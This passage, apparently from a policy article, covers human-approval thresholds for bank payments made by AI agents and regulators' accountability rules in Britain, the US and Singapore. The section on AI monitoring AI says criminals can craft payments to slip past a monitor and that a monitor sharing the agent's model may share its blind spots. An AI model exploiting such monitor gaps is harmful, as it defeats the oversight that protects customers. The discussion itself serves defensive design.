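The middle column implies that the worse a bank's reviewers are, the fewer payments are worth sending to them, so a bank could use its own poor checking as a reason to check less. The right-hand column shows why that would be a bad reason. Without review, the expected loss on the house payment is £400, and a reviewer who catches 5% of errors reduces it only to £380. That review prevents £20 of loss for £5, so it is still worth doing, but the buyer is hardly any safer. A bank in that position should give its reviewers better information or rely on another safeguard, such as verifying the payee's account.

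A bank can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors. If the reviewers catch 12 of 40, the rate is 30% and the threshold is about £16,700, though with a sample of only 40, chance could change the result considerably.

**Error probability** varies from payment to payment, which is the best argument for the FSB's final wording. An agent might make a mistake once in 10,000 payments to a supplier it has paid for years, but once in 100 when the supplier's account details changed last week. If the same person reviews both kinds of payment, the threshold for review is £100,000 for the old account and £1,000 for the new one. A single limit of £10,000 would unnecessarily send a routine £50,000 payment for review, but would let a £5,000 payment to the new account through unchecked, even if the account belonged to a thief.

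The loss in the formula is the amount nobody can recover, which may be far less than the payment. If a bank normally recovers 90% of mistaken card payments, only a tenth of each is at risk, so the £10,000 threshold rises to £100,000 for card payments. CHAPS payments are final, so a bank should assume that none of the money can be recovered.

The threshold also depends on whose loss the bank counts. Under terms that several American banks introduced in 2026, customers bear the loss when their own agents make a mistake. A bank that counted only its own losses would therefore enter a figure close to zero and conclude that no payment needs approval, whatever its size. If it counted the customer's loss, it would get the threshold in the table. Even that is too high for many households, because the formula treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £400,000 as equivalent to losing £400 for certain. Someone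 whose life savings are in the payment would pay more than £400 to avoid that risk.

### Why a lower trigger can be worse

A cautious bank that sets the trigger low and has people review nearly everything may make those reviews less effective, because reviewers have limited time and their catch rate falls as the queue grows.

Suppose a bank's agents make 1,000 payments a day: 900 of £1,000, 90 of £20,000 and 10 of £200,000. The bank has about 17 hours of reviewers' time a day. If reviewers check only the 100 largest payments, they have ten minutes for each and catch half the errors. Checking all 1,000 would leave them one minute for each, and they might catch a tenth.

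| | Value reviewed | Errors caught | Expected loss prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 largest payments | £3.8 million | 50% | £1,900 |
| All 1,000 payments | £4.7 million | 10% | £470 |

The staff cost the same £500 in both cases, but reviewing everything prevents about a quarter as much loss and no longer covers its cost. The drop in the catch rate from 50% to 10% is a guess. With these payments, reviewing everything would be better only if the rate stayed above about 40%.

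### Using AI to monitor AI

In its draft, the FSB accepted that people can't continuously monitor every decision as agents multiply, and recommended adding AI that monitors other AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes the FSB as saying that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". Knight Capital had this problem in 2012 with much simpler software.

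A monitor can make human review far more productive. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and the monitor flags 20 payments with a 60% chance of including the bad one. A flagged payment then has a 3% chance of being wrong, instead of 0.1%. If each review costs £5 and reviewers catch half the errors, reviewing a flagged payment is worthwhile above £333. The other 980 payments are safer than average, so their threshold rises from £10,000 without a monitor to about £24,500. With separate thresholds for the two groups, the bank's staff spend their time where errors are most likely.

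These figures assume that the monitor and the reviewer miss different errors, which may not be true. If a forged invoice fools the agent, it may well fool a monitor built on the same model, much as Citibank's three approvers shared one misunderstanding about their software. A criminal who learns what the monitor ignores can also design payments to get past it. Like a human reviewer, a monitor is more useful if it has separate information, such as the bank's own record of a supplier's past accounts. Even then, a person should review the very largest payments, even if the monitor finds no problem.

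Under the draft, firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. The FSB cannot enforce this, and whether they are in fact accountable depends on national law.

### Britain can fine the manager

Suppose a bank's own agent sends £400,000 of a customer's money to the wrong account, and the bank had set no trigger that would have stopped it. In Britain, the bank would normally have to refund the customer because the payment was unauthorised. Regulators could then ask which manager was responsible.

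Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, in force for banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager personally, but only if it proves that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Buying the technology from someone else is no defence. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. A move to a new computer system in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts, and the regulator found that he hadn't done enough to make sure TSB supervised the company running the project. A manager who accepted an AI supplier's word that its agent was ready would be in a similar position.

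It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps with an AI agent, and MPs on the House of Commons Treasury Committee had pressed the FCA for guidance. The Mills Review, published in July 2026, raised the related problem of who is accountable once a customer delegates decisions to software. In October the FCA responded to the review's recommendations in a speech and published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

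The FCA did not propose new rules. It expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their own areas, and to treat human oversight as more than a formality, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, which left staff with no clear way to raise problems. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use.

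The case studies aren't binding, but they could make the binding rule easier to enforce. A manager whose bank had no approval trigger for large payments would find it harder to argue that this was reasonable after the FCA and the FSB had both published advice on human oversight. The FCA's Consumer Duty is also binding, and it requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers whether or not they use AI.

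### American model guidance leaves agents out

American banks have followed supervisory guidance on models since 2011. It was written for statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. Banks were expected to test a model before using it, have independent staff challenge it and monitor the results. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance with a version that covers traditional models and simpler kinds of AI. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies considered too new and fast-changing.

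The odd result is that the guidance covers a bank's fraud-scoring model, which can only block or delay a payment, but not an agent that can send the payment. The OCC's November 2026 examination framework does cover newer AI but adds no requirements.

American supervisors can still act, because their real power comes from banking statutes that cover "unsafe or unsound" practices of any kind. Neither version of the model guidance has the force of law. In October 2020, two months after the Revlon payment, the OCC fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing weaknesses in its risk management and controls. The agencies can also penalise individuals. John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, agreed in 2020 to pay $17.5 million and never work in banking again, because of the bank's sales practices. But no American rule requires a bank to name in advance the person responsible for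 its payment agents, so an investigator may first have to work out who that was.

### Singapore covers agents, but in guidelines

The AI risk guidelines that MAS proposed in November 2025 explicitly cover AI agents and apply to all kinds of financial institutions. Firms would keep a list of their AI systems and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The reliance criterion suits agents well, because a system that sends a £400,000 payment without asking anyone would get a higher rating, and need stronger controls, than one that drafts the same payment for a cashier.

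Breaking a MAS guideline isn't an offence and doesn't lead to a fine by itself, although MAS can consider the breach when it assesses how risky a firm is. The same applies to Singapore's guidelines on individual accountability, which ask firms to identify the senior managers responsible for each core function. MAS puts its binding requirements in notices, one of which requires a bank to tell MAS within an hour of discovering a serious failure in a critical system.

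| | Enforceable duties | Expectations only |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Senior managers' duty to take reasonable steps; Consumer Duty; refunds for unauthorised payments | The FCA's examples of good and poor practice |
| United States | The ban on unsafe or unsound practices; refunds under Regulation E | Model risk guidance, which leaves out agents; the OCC's framework |
| Singapore | MAS notices, including those on technology failures | Guidelines on AI risk and on individual accountability |
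| FSB | None | All 12 practices |

No country in the table has a binding rule that an AI agent must ask a person before making a payment above a certain size. Britain comes closest to holding someone responsible when a firm sets no such threshold, because it gives a named manager a personal duty. The regulator would still have to show that a reasonable manager would have set one, and until there are a few such cases, managers can't be sure what is expected of them.

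The FSB wrote these practices for financial institutions, and they concern agents that banks use themselves. A customer's agent, such as Meta's Muse, comes from a technology company. GFMA noted that banking rules often don't reach technology suppliers in other countries, and that banks may lack the bargaining power to get information from them, even as paying customers. A bank has no contract with the maker of a customer's agent. It can still apply its own trigger to any payment that leaves the account, whether a person or an agent requested it, and hold the payment until the customer confirms it in a way the agent can't imitate.
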